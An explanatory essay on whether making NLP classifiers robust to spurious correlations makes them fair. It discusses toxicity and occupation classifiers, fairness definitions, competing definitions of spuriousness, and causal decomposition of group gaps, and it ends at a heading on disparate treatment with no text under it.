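# Whether removing spurious correlations can make natural language processing models fair

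## The argument that a more robust text model is a fairer one

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. It is often used for classification, in which a program takes in a text and returns a label, such as spam or not spam, or a score for how likely the label is. News sites and forums use classifiers to filter comments. Perspective API, a service from the Google technology incubator Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, name The New York Times among its users and report that the service tended to give comments with words such as "woman" or "gay" higher toxicity scores than they deserved.

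Some of the toxicity scores look absurd. Slides from Data Council, a conference organiser, give 0.82 out of 1 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found the same problem with "I am a gay man" in early classifiers that Jigsaw trained on Wikipedia discussions. They call this unintended bias, meaning that a model treats social groups differently in a way its makers did not want.

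Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, measured the extent of the fault in Perspective's first toxicity model. They made test sentences by inserting identity terms (words that name a social group) into templates, half of them plainly toxic and half plainly harmless. Given a random harmless sentence containing "homosexual" and a random toxic sentence without it, the model scored the toxic one higher only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

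Some researchers attribute such errors to models' reliance on spurious correlations, which are associations between an input feature and a label that a model should not use. Methods already existed for making models robust, so that they keep performing well when irrelevant parts of the input, or the source of the data, change. If the bias is a spurious correlation, those methods should remove it too, and a more robust model should be fairer.

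### How a classifier picks up identity terms

A classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. The simplest kind turns each comment into a row of ones and zeros, with x₁ = 1 if the first word of the vocabulary occurs in the comment, x₂ = 1 if the second does, and so on. Every word has a weight w. The classifier adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

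score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training compares each comment's score with its label and computes a loss, which is large when a confident score is wrong. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total loss, and repeats. Neural networks replace the plain sum with many layers and can respond to word order and context, but training them still keeps whatever lowers the loss on the labelled examples.

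This procedure does not distinguish words that make a comment toxic from words that merely appear in toxic comments. In the 127,820 Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the same rate held across the full dataset, roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" would be toxic, by Bayes' rule (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier with no other information would therefore be right more often than not if it flagged every comment containing the word.

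The classifier can also use the other words in a comment. Insults account for much of the toxicity, and the weight on "gay" would shrink if the data contained enough harmless comments about gay people, but it contained too few. Dixon and colleagues explain that their networks could in principle have used context, but with so little data no error signal forced them to, so they overgeneralised. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because the test comments usually come from the same source with the same imbalance, and the shortcut works there too.

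### Civil Comments and Bias in Bios

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. The larger, Civil Comments, comes from Borkan and colleagues and contains 1,804,875 comments from online discussion forums. Crowd workers rated each comment for toxicity, which the guidelines define as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. For about 450,000 comments, they also marked which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities the text refers to. Human annotators catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. Jigsaw put the same comments on the competition site Kaggle, so many papers call the dataset Jigsaw.

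In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues report that, among comments marked for identity, raters labelled about 28% of those about Black people toxic, against about 11% overall. A classifier given only the information that a comment was about Black people would minimise its loss by scoring it 0.28, however polite the comment was. Borkan and colleagues report an average of 8% across the full 1.8 million comments and 28.38% for comments about gay people. But their figure for comments about heterosexual people is 22.77%, so the higher rates seem to come partly from people quarrelling over the topic, and not only from the mention of a minority.

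*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for predicting a person's occupation from an online biography. It contains 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The researchers removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. In their example, a text about a Lehigh graduate with experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes should yield "nurse". They took each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits the data to men and women. Such predictions matter in recruitment, where a system that fails to recognise a female surgeon as a surgeon will not show her surgeons' jobs.

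The identity labels in Civil Comments record who a comment is about, not who wrote it. In Bias in Bios, the group is that of the person described, who is often also the writer. Later work has kept to similar tests. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, from 2024, for example, still measures false positives on the Wikipedia comments of Dixon and colleagues.

### What counts as fair

Researchers define fairness for a classifier in several ways, and the same model can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose, for example, that a moderation system checks 1,000 comments about gay people and 1,000 on other subjects.

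| Comments about | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Other subjects | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the system flags. It is 160 / (160 + 640), or 20%, for comments about gay people and 45 / (45 + 855), or 5%, for the others, so a harmless comment about gay people is four times as likely to be flagged. The true positive rate, the share of toxic comments that the system flags, is 80% for both groups.

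In the usual notation Y is the true label (1 for toxic), Ŷ the prediction, and A the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or religion on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Here A records which group a comment is about. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The invented system flags 32% of the first row and 12.5% of the second, so it misses demographic parity by 19.5 percentage points.

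Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this standard condemns even a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in their true labels. A perfect system would flag 200 comments in the first row and 100 in the second. To equalise the rates it would have to let 100 toxic comments about gay people stand, or flag 100 harmless comments on other subjects, or some mixture of the two. Parity also permits careful decisions in one group and careless ones in the other, so long as the percentages match. In its place they propose equalized odds, which compares only cases with the same true label:

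P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. The hypothetical system fails this criterion only because its false positive rates differ between groups. A perfect classifier always meets the criterion.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. It suits Bias in Bios, where the harm is that a classifier fails to recognise a person's occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of words, correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter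 relying on the classifier would start with a pool containing a smaller share of women than the profession itself. For toxicity, where Y = 1 means removal, the false positive rate matters at least as much.

A model can have equal error rates across groups and still perform badly. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, add up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate. They note that a model with a true positive rate of zero for every group would get a perfect score on the true-positive half of this measure.

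Counterfactual fairness is a different sort of requirement. It concerns the individual case, and demands that the prediction would be the same had the protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. X stands for the remaining observed facts about the person, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction that would have resulted had A been a′. No table of counts can settle whether this holds, because it depends on cases that never occurred. One has to assume a causal model, an account of which variables influence which.

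For text, researchers usually use a narrower test. They make a counterfactual text, a copy of the original edited in one respect, and compare the model's predictions for the two. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, a 2018 paper that swaps "gay" for "straight" and "Asian" for "American", calls its version counterfactual token fairness and acknowledges that it is more limited than the general idea. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that changing "she" to "he" in a biography shows how the classifier would treat that biography with male pronouns. It is harder to know how the classifier would treat the same person had she been a man, because much else in the biography might also have been different.

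### The argument in four steps

With these definitions in hand, the case for expecting robustness to bring fairness runs as follows.

1. The bias is a spurious association. The model treats groups differently because some trace of the group went together with a label in the training data, and the model should not rely on that link.
2. Researchers can isolate the association in text. They can find the words that carry it and change or discount them, while leaving alone whatever bears on the correct label.
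3. Training can remove the model's dependence on it, so that the predictions no longer change when those words do.
4. A model without that dependence is fair.

The argument is most convincing for the film festival sentence. Its score of 0.82 is plainly due in part to "gay" and "lesbian", which have no bearing on whether the sentence is rude. The sentence would be just as harmless with "jazz" in their place. If the model is trained to give both versions the same score, a website that uses it is no longer more likely to remove an announcement of a gay film festival than an announcement of a jazz one.

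These steps are separate claims, though, and need different evidence. Whether an association is spurious depends on how the data came about and what the model is for. Whether it can be isolated depends on how language works, and whether it can be removed depends on optimisation. The last claim, that the resulting model is fairer, depends on the definition of fairness. Each claim can fail while the others hold. In the invented table, suppose that 100 of the 160 false alarms about gay people came from the word "gay" and the other 60 from quoted slurs or heated but civil argument. A model that didn't depend on the word would have a false positive rate of 7.5% instead of 20%, a large improvement but still 1.5 times the 5% rate for other subjects.

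A fair model is also different from a fair outcome. Dixon and colleagues use "unfair" only for the effect of an application on people. If a model gives comments containing "gay" toxicity scores that are too high, a website that removes every comment above a threshold will remove harmless comments containing the word. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same harmless comments may appear sooner and other comments later.

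### Who has relied on it, and why it appeals

*Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) states the argument explicitly and describes it as a common motivation for two bodies of work. The first develops explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. If "gay" contributed most to the prediction for a harmless comment, the developer has found a fault to repair. The second adds counterfactual texts to the training data so that the label is no longer correlated with the irrelevant word. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), an example of the second, changes several identity terms in a text at once, with the stated aim of making the classifier invariant to them and thereby fair.

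Adragna and colleagues base this argument on invariant learning, which trains a model on several environments (data sources in which the same task occurs with different correlations) and favours features that predict equally well in all of them. In their example, a mention of a racial minority may be a strong sign that a comment is toxic on a white supremacist forum, but it is a much weaker sign on a forum that welcomes diversity. A model that learns to rely on such mentions from the first forum will wrongly flag harmless comments about minorities on the second, and these errors are both a failure of robustness and a form of unfairness.

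Pruksachatkun and colleagues start from robustness methods for word substitution, which guarantee that a model's prediction stays the same when someone replaces words with near-synonyms. They reason that "She is a good singer" and "He is a good singer" should get the same sentiment label, so a method that protects against harmless substitutions might also keep predictions stable when the gender changes. They report gains on most of their fairness measures.

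This argument is attractive because it implies that one technique can improve both fairness and accuracy, at least when the model has to work on data unlike its training set. People often discuss fairness as reducing accuracy, and demographic parity can force a model to give up correct predictions. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) list three failings of models built on correlation: errors on unfamiliar data, unequal performance across groups, and predictions that are hard to interpret. They suggest that causal reasoning could help with each. The technique is also practical because websites seldom have demographic information about the people who comment, whereas identity terms appear in the text itself.

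The argument also seems to turn a moral question into an engineering one. Nobody has to decide what groups owe one another if the bias is just a bad predictor, like the formatting of a hospital's records in a diagnostic model. Balkır and colleagues accept that robustness methods have reduced unintended bias in practice. But they think the methods work only on biases that are "present and identifiable as token-level spurious correlations", and they doubt that the associations behind many stereotypes are spurious.

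## What makes a correlation spurious, and whether stereotypes qualify

Whether Balkır and colleagues are right to doubt that stereotypes rest on spurious associations depends on the meaning of "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a person doing the same task would not use it. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

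These reasons often coincide, which may be why few papers choose between them. With stereotypes, though, one reason can apply without another. For example, a method that removes unstable correlations will leave a stable one in place, however harmful it is.

### Correlations that are not causal

A correlation is usually considered causal if changing one thing would change the other. Otherwise, it may come from chance or from a confounder, a third thing that affects both. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes. If the users who choose that icon write more often about childbirth, and the forum's readers rarely like posts on that topic, changing the icon would not affect the number of likes.

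The way examples are selected for a dataset can also create a spurious correlation. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high ratings in the dataset, even if people don't like horror films in general any more than other films.

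Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, applied the causal idea to individual words. They considered a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be "a determining factor in assigning a label to a sentence". Their main example is "Spielberg" in film reviews. Their classifier gave the name a positive weight because many of Spielberg's films had good reviews, but the name itself expresses no opinion. To estimate a word's effect, they looked for pairs of sentences with different words in similar contexts. A phrase about a film working "under the direction of spielberg" and a similar phrase with "kevin" were both positive, whereas "it's refreshing to see a movie that" and "it's rare to see a movie that" had opposite labels. Two annotators who sorted words into genuine and spurious agreed on 96% of them.

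Some words resist this sorting. "Not" can turn a positive review into a negative one, so it affects the label, but a model that treats every sentence with "not" as negative is still taking a shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, therefore separate two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label y would change if something else replaced the word xᵢ:

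PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label y:

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

A word's necessity and sufficiency for a label both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. "Spielberg" scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a model has to use it, but only together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues measure spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, so they call both words spurious. However, they want models to be insensitive only to "Spielberg".

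Whether an identity term matters to a text's toxicity depends on how it is used. In the film festival announcement, "gay" matters as little as "Spielberg". But in "gay people disgust me", replacing "gay people" with "wet socks" removes the attack. A toxicity classifier without access to identity terms would miss some of what makes a comment toxic.

### Correlations that change between environments

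Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Grass is a strong sign of a cow in both countries, but its strength varies, whereas the animal's shape should be a reliable sign in both. They look for a representation Φ, meaning a way of summarising the input, that satisfies

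E[Y | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Y | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every summary h that occurs in both. In words, inputs with the same summary must have the same expected label wherever they come from.

This definition is attractive because researchers can check stability in ordinary data, unlike a claim about cases that never occurred. There is also some reason to expect stable correlations to be causal. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that word frequencies vary between sources more than basic facts about language do, so a correlation that comes from frequencies alone is less likely to hold across sources.

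But stability is only a clue, because *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that a few environments are generally not enough to tell which associations would hold across a much wider range. That range can't include every conceivable dataset either. Bell and Wang note that any correlation fails in some conceivable dataset, so all correlations would be spurious if every dataset counted. Researchers have particular changes in the data in mind, but they rarely specify them.

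### Judgements of relevance and of harm

Veitch and colleagues start from an informal definition: a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on something in the input that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". They call that something Z, and write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z, meaning that its predictions do not change when Z does, if

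f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

This is an exact requirement on the model, but it gives no help in choosing Z. Whether a film's genre may influence its predicted rating depends on the application, and they leave that to the analyst. (They also define a narrower, "purely spurious" association, which affects the fairness measures that an invariant model satisfies.)

The available labels influence what seems relevant. Bell and Wang reproduce a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in which a person is holding up a fish. Its only label is "tench", so by the usual standard the person is irrelevant background, although whoever took the picture probably saw the person as the main subject. Asking which features a human would use doesn't reliably identify the relevant ones either, since humans use stereotypes too.

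Other researchers call a correlation spurious because using it does harm, or just because it involves a protected attribute. Bell and Wang mention a set of celebrity photographs in which 95% of the blond people are women, so a hair-colour classifier tends to rely on gender. Researchers treat this as a standard case of spurious correlation, although a wrong guess about hair colour does little harm.

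### Any association with a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, go further than anyone else. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label, and so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every word xᵢ and every label y. With two labels, half of the texts containing any given word should have each label. That applies even to "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and does not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that somebody who only wants accurate labels for film reviews should exploit the correlation. Their interest is in testing whether a machine understands how sentiment works, and for that purpose the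 word is a way to cheat.

Real datasets look nothing like this, and collecting more data does not help. Suppose that half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but the people gathering reviews discard each negative one containing the word with probability r. The positive share of the remaining reviews with "amazing" is then 1 / (2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. A larger sample has the same expected share but less noise, so smaller deviations become detectable. A positive share of 52% is well within chance for a word that occurs 100 times, but eight standard errors from a half for one that occurs 40,000 times. Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found statistically significant links to a label for a very large number of words. The words with the strongest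 evidence of a link to the "neither" label were "for" and "to".

If toxicity detection is a competency problem, neither "gay" nor "idiot" should be informative on its own about whether a text is toxic. The definition therefore gives a developer no reason to address one word's correlation before the other's.

Eisenstein uses a toy model to show that a word can be informative about a label without affecting it. In the model, praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each make up a share (1 + α)/4 of restaurant reviews, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each make up (1 − α)/4. The positive share of pizza reviews is therefore (1 + α)/2, or 80% if α is 0.6. "Pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review. If the site's users preferred sushi, α would be negative and the correlation would reverse.

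If reviewers wrote "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, half of the reviews with "delicious" would be positive, and so would half of those with "wasn't", so no single word would be informative. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment every time. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where a word is informative even though the label does not depend on it. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task, because word counts alone cannot show what the label depends on.

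### Four associations under the five definitions

In the table, "yes" means that the association counts as spurious under that definition.

| Association | Not causal | Unstable | Irrelevant to the analyst | Any single word | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" and positive reviews | Yes | Yes, if he makes bad films | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Gay" and toxicity | Yes, except in attacks on gay people | Yes, the strength varies by forum | Yes, in harmless comments | Yes | Yes |
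| Women and nursing | Yes for the pronoun, no for the person's gender | Mostly no | Depends on the task | Yes, for "she" | Yes, in recruitment |
| A dialect and offensiveness | Yes for real offence, no for the annotators' labels | No, if annotators everywhere share a bias | Only if the analyst knows the dialect | Yes, for dialect words | Yes |

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that "Spielberg" ends up close to words of praise in a trained model's internal representation, and "gay" and "black" close to offensive words. Researchers disagree about whether correlations between identity terms and toxicity are spurious. Wang and Culotta conclude that they are, reasoning that ethnic terms go with toxicity because those groups are often victims of harassment, not because the terms are toxic. Bell and Wang begin with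 the same harassment but call it a "true, stable, yet unfortunate fact" and conclude that the correlation is not spurious, though a model that uses it will penalise innocent comments. They disagree because Wang and Culotta are asking whether the word makes a comment toxic, while Bell and Wang are asking whether the correlation reflects something real.

Both could also be right about stability, since mentions of gay people may be correlated with abuse on most forums, but more strongly on some than on others. Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, a difference in strength is enough to make a correlation spurious, as with cows and grass.

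Dialect is also awkward because it can affect a post's label without affecting whether the post is offensive. This happens if annotators misread the dialect and mark harmless posts as offensive. A model learns only from the labels, and if other datasets rely on annotators with the same bias, the correlation will also be stable. Relying on an analyst's judgement is risky here as well. Balkır and colleagues give the example of slurs that a community has reclaimed. When such a slur triggers a false alarm, a person unfamiliar with that usage might think the model had a good reason. Wang and Culotta's annotators agreed on nearly everything, but their few disagreements were mostly over slang and abbreviations.

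### The objection from real inequality

The association between women and nursing is the hardest of the four to dismiss as an accident of the data. Balkır and colleagues use gender and occupation as their example in the following objection.

1. Gender and occupation are correlated in the world, and the reasons are systemic. The correlation is not the result of chance or an unrepresentative sample.
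2. It will therefore appear in a wide variety of datasets.
3. A method that discards only unstable or non-causal associations will keep it.
4. So if researchers do not want a model to reproduce it, they have to decide that on normative grounds.

The facts behind the objection are fairly well established. Bell and Wang note that most nurses worldwide are women and most chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, are men.

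Suppose a stability test is applied to two recruitment websites in different countries. Each has biographies of 1,000 nurses, of whom 90% are women, and 1,000 surgeons, of whom 15% are women. On both sites, 900 of the 1,050 women are nurses (86%), compared with 100 of the 950 men (11%). The sites can differ in layout, in the length of their biographies and in the phrases people use. A method that compares the sites can learn to ignore these differences, but the comparison gives no reason to ignore gender, because gender predicts occupation equally well on both.

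The result changes if the second country has a less segregated labour market. If women there are 70% of nurses and 30% of surgeons, then 70% of the women and 30% of the men on its site are nurses. Gender is less informative about occupation on that site than on the first, and under this method that difference is a reason to discard it.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created such a difference deliberately. They resampled Bias in Bios so that people's gender matched the stereotype for their occupation in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, they reversed the stereotype completely. An ordinary classifier for physicians and nurses classified 35% of these cases correctly, while one trained with the method of Arjovsky and colleagues classified 83.6% correctly. But Grunenwald and colleagues note that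 without any difference between environments, the method cannot detect instability and amounts to ordinary training. It would therefore keep the stereotype on the two imagined sites with identical labour markets, which is consistent with the objection.

### Stable correlations that are not causal

The objection is weaker where it relies on stable correlations being causal. Balkır and colleagues suggest that many undesirable correlations are "causal in nature" and will therefore persist across datasets. But some stable correlations are not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tide height and the brightness of the night sky. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other, but changing the tide would not brighten the sky. A causal link can also produce an unstable correlation. The word "delicious" affects the sentiment of a review, but it stops being informative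 on its own if half of the reviewers write "wasn't delicious".

The systemic causes that Balkır and colleagues have in mind act on people. Upbringing, schooling and hiring steer more women than men into nursing, and these are largely indirect effects of gender on occupation. But these causes do not make the pronoun in a biography a cause of its label. Changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography doesn't change the fact that the person is a nurse, so the pronoun is as spurious as "Spielberg" by Wang and Culotta's test.

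The correlation between "Spielberg" and positive reviews also has a causal explanation, since good directors tend to make good films, and good films tend to get good reviews. People don't take this as a reason for a sentiment classifier to rely on the director's name, because the rest of the text gives the reviewer's opinion. A biography could likewise make gender redundant for predicting a person's job, but only if the rest of the biography leaves little doubt about what the job is.

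We can work out how clear it would have to be for the first imagined site. If we assume that male and female nurses write alike, and that male and female surgeons do too, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer is a nurse.

| How often nurses write such a text, compared with surgeons | If the writer is a woman | If the writer is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 86% | 11% |
| 9 times as often | 98% | 51% |
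| 99 times as often | 99.8% | 92% |
| Only nurses write it | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the text is enough to identify the occupation, so a developer can remove gender without losing accuracy. In the first row, somebody "working with diabetic patients at a large hospital" could be a nurse or a surgeon. If all 2,000 biographies were that vague, a classifier that guessed from gender alone would classify about 1,750 people correctly, compared with about 1,000 for one that ignored gender. It would misclassify the other 250, who are all the male nurses and female surgeons.

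That classifier would do equally well on the second site if the labour market there were the same, so neither accuracy nor robustness gives a reason to reject it. The reason has to be that it is wrong to sort people by gender, or to disadvantage every man in nursing and every woman in surgery for other people's convenience. Balkır and colleagues are therefore right that the developer faces a normative decision, at least when the text is ambiguous. They are less convincing if they mean that the association between pronoun and occupation cannot be spurious, because it clearly is under the causal definition.

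A defender of the stability test could reply that the two sites are too alike, and add an imaginary environment in which women make up half of both professions. Gender would be uninformative there, and so unstable across the full set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues allow hypothetical environments, even one without the Sun, but someone still has to decide that a labour market without segregation should be included. Bell and Wang describe this as a choice between representing the world as it is and as it could be. Adding the environment builds that choice into the training data, where it is harder to notice.

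### Balancing every word instead

Gardner and colleagues' definition might seem to avoid the decision. It counts every association with a single word as spurious, so a developer can balance the data until no word is informative, which also removes the link between "she" and nursing.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing a dataset removes both too little and too much. It gives a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still get all four right by memorising the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will be wrong about "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would require "not good" to be positive half the time, leaving nothing to learn. In general,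 balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information in the dataset. The paper leaves open whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the useful information.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone should want to find it. Writers leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are pleased to get a present. Some presents are unwelcome, but a model without any defaults would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on more texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that they learn when a default does not apply. They would also let models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence in which a film, "to my great surprise", turned out differently than the writer expected. The classifier labeled it "positive"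 with 99.99% confidence, although the writer could equally have been disappointed. Declining to answer would also help with the vague biographies, since a classifier that does not have to guess has less reason to rely on gender.

Schwartz and Stanovsky make one exception to their defence of defaults. They think there is good reason to stop a model from learning correlations between professions and gender or race, because these can do harm in public-facing systems such as translation or automated lending. The exception is hard to justify on statistical grounds. "A nurse is probably a woman" is the same sort of default as "someone who gets a present is probably pleased". Both are usually true, sometimes false, and useful when the text leaves a gap. The nurse default differs in its effect on men who are nurses and women who are not. Schwartz and Stanovsky expect balancing to be only a partial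 remedy even here, because a dataset in which "she" is equally common in every occupation may still contain pairs of words that connect gender with the job.

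## Causal paths from group membership to an outcome

Gender can be connected with a person's job or pay in several ways, and people who object to one may accept another. An employer might pay women less for the same work. Women might also study subjects that lead to lower salaries, or be younger on average than the men at the same firm. Causal accounts of discrimination divide the gap between two groups into three parts, which are meant to measure these connections separately.

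The direct effect of group membership on the outcome does not pass through any other measured variable. The indirect effect passes through mediators, such as education, which group membership influences and which in turn influence the outcome. The spurious effect comes from background factors, such as age, that are correlated with group membership but not caused by it.

### Dividing a pay gap

Zhang and Bareinboim proposed the usual formula in 2018. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, report their results with signs that make the three parts add up:

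E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = DE + IE + SE

Let Y be salary, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women, and let W stand for the mediators. Y(a, W(a′)) is the salary a person would have if their sex were a, while their mediators had the values they would have had under a′. The three parts are then

DE = E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y(0, W(0)) | A = 0]

IE = E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0]

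SE = E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 0]

Suppose a firm pays everyone a base salary of $40,000, adds $15,000 for an engineering degree and $10,000 for being over 40, and subtracts $4,000 for being a woman. Half of the men and 30% of the women have the degree, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women are over 40. The formula starts with the men's figures and replaces them with the women's one step at a time.

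| Group | Average salary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | $53,500 | |
| The same men, with the deduction for women | $49,500 | −$4,000 (direct) |
| The same men, also with women's rate of engineering degrees | $46,500 | −$3,000 (indirect) |
| Women as they are | $44,500 | −$2,000 (spurious) |

When the effects interact, the split depends on the order of the changes. If the degree added only $10,000 for women, the gap would be $8,500. Changing sex first and education second would make $6,500 of it direct and $2,000 indirect, while changing education first would make $5,500 direct and $3,000 indirect. Neither order is wrong, so the size of the direct effect depends partly on a convention.

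### What removing the spurious part would do

If the firm's men and women had the same ages, the gap would fall from $9,000 to $7,000. The remaining $7,000 is a causal effect of sex, and it includes the $4,000 deduction, the part most people would call unfair. So a method that removes only non-causal associations would leave that deduction in place.

In real data, removing the spurious part can even widen a gap. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed an American health survey and found that Black and Hispanic respondents had a diabetes risk 5.7 percentage points higher than white respondents through the direct path. Differences in education, income, body mass and exercise added another 2.7 points. But the minority respondents were younger, which lowered their risk by 5.2 points. The overall gap was therefore about 3.2 points, and it would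 be about 8.4 without the spurious effect of age.

The spurious part can itself result from discrimination. The firm's men might be older because it refused to hire women until twenty years ago. The $2,000 would then be due to discrimination, even though the formula counts it as non-causal.

Work on text classifiers uses the word "spurious" differently. The spurious feature is usually a cue such as a pronoun, which affects the classifier's output but not the person's job. An association that is spurious in the world is therefore a direct effect on the prediction. Researchers who remove a classifier's dependence on identity terms are mostly trying to remove this direct effect, and the other two parts remain.

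If a program recommended salaries at the invented firm by applying the firm's rules without the deduction for women, its recommendations for men and women would still differ by $5,000 on average. If the firm employed equal numbers of men and women and retrained the program on past salaries without data on sex, the difference would be about $5,300, because degrees and age partly predict sex.

### Permitted paths

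Whether the remaining $5,000 is unfair depends on why the firm ties pay to degrees and age. Many people would accept the $3,000 that comes from education if engineers do more valuable work, but the degree requirement looks more like an excuse if the job is answering the telephone. In causal accounts, the analyst makes this decision by marking some paths as permitted. The justification is often called "business necessity", a term borrowed from law.

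Okanović and colleagues let the user list variables that justify a difference. A path from sex to salary is permitted if it passes through at least one of these variables. If the list contains only education, the path from sex through education to salary is permitted, as is the one through education and then employment, but paths that bypass education are not.

If a variable is on the list, any of its causes that sex also influences must be on the list too. Otherwise, the data cannot determine the effects without stronger assumptions. For example, a user who wants to permit differences in employment would also have to permit differences in education, because education affects employment. This condition is mathematical, and it can require users to permit differences they consider unfair.

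### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

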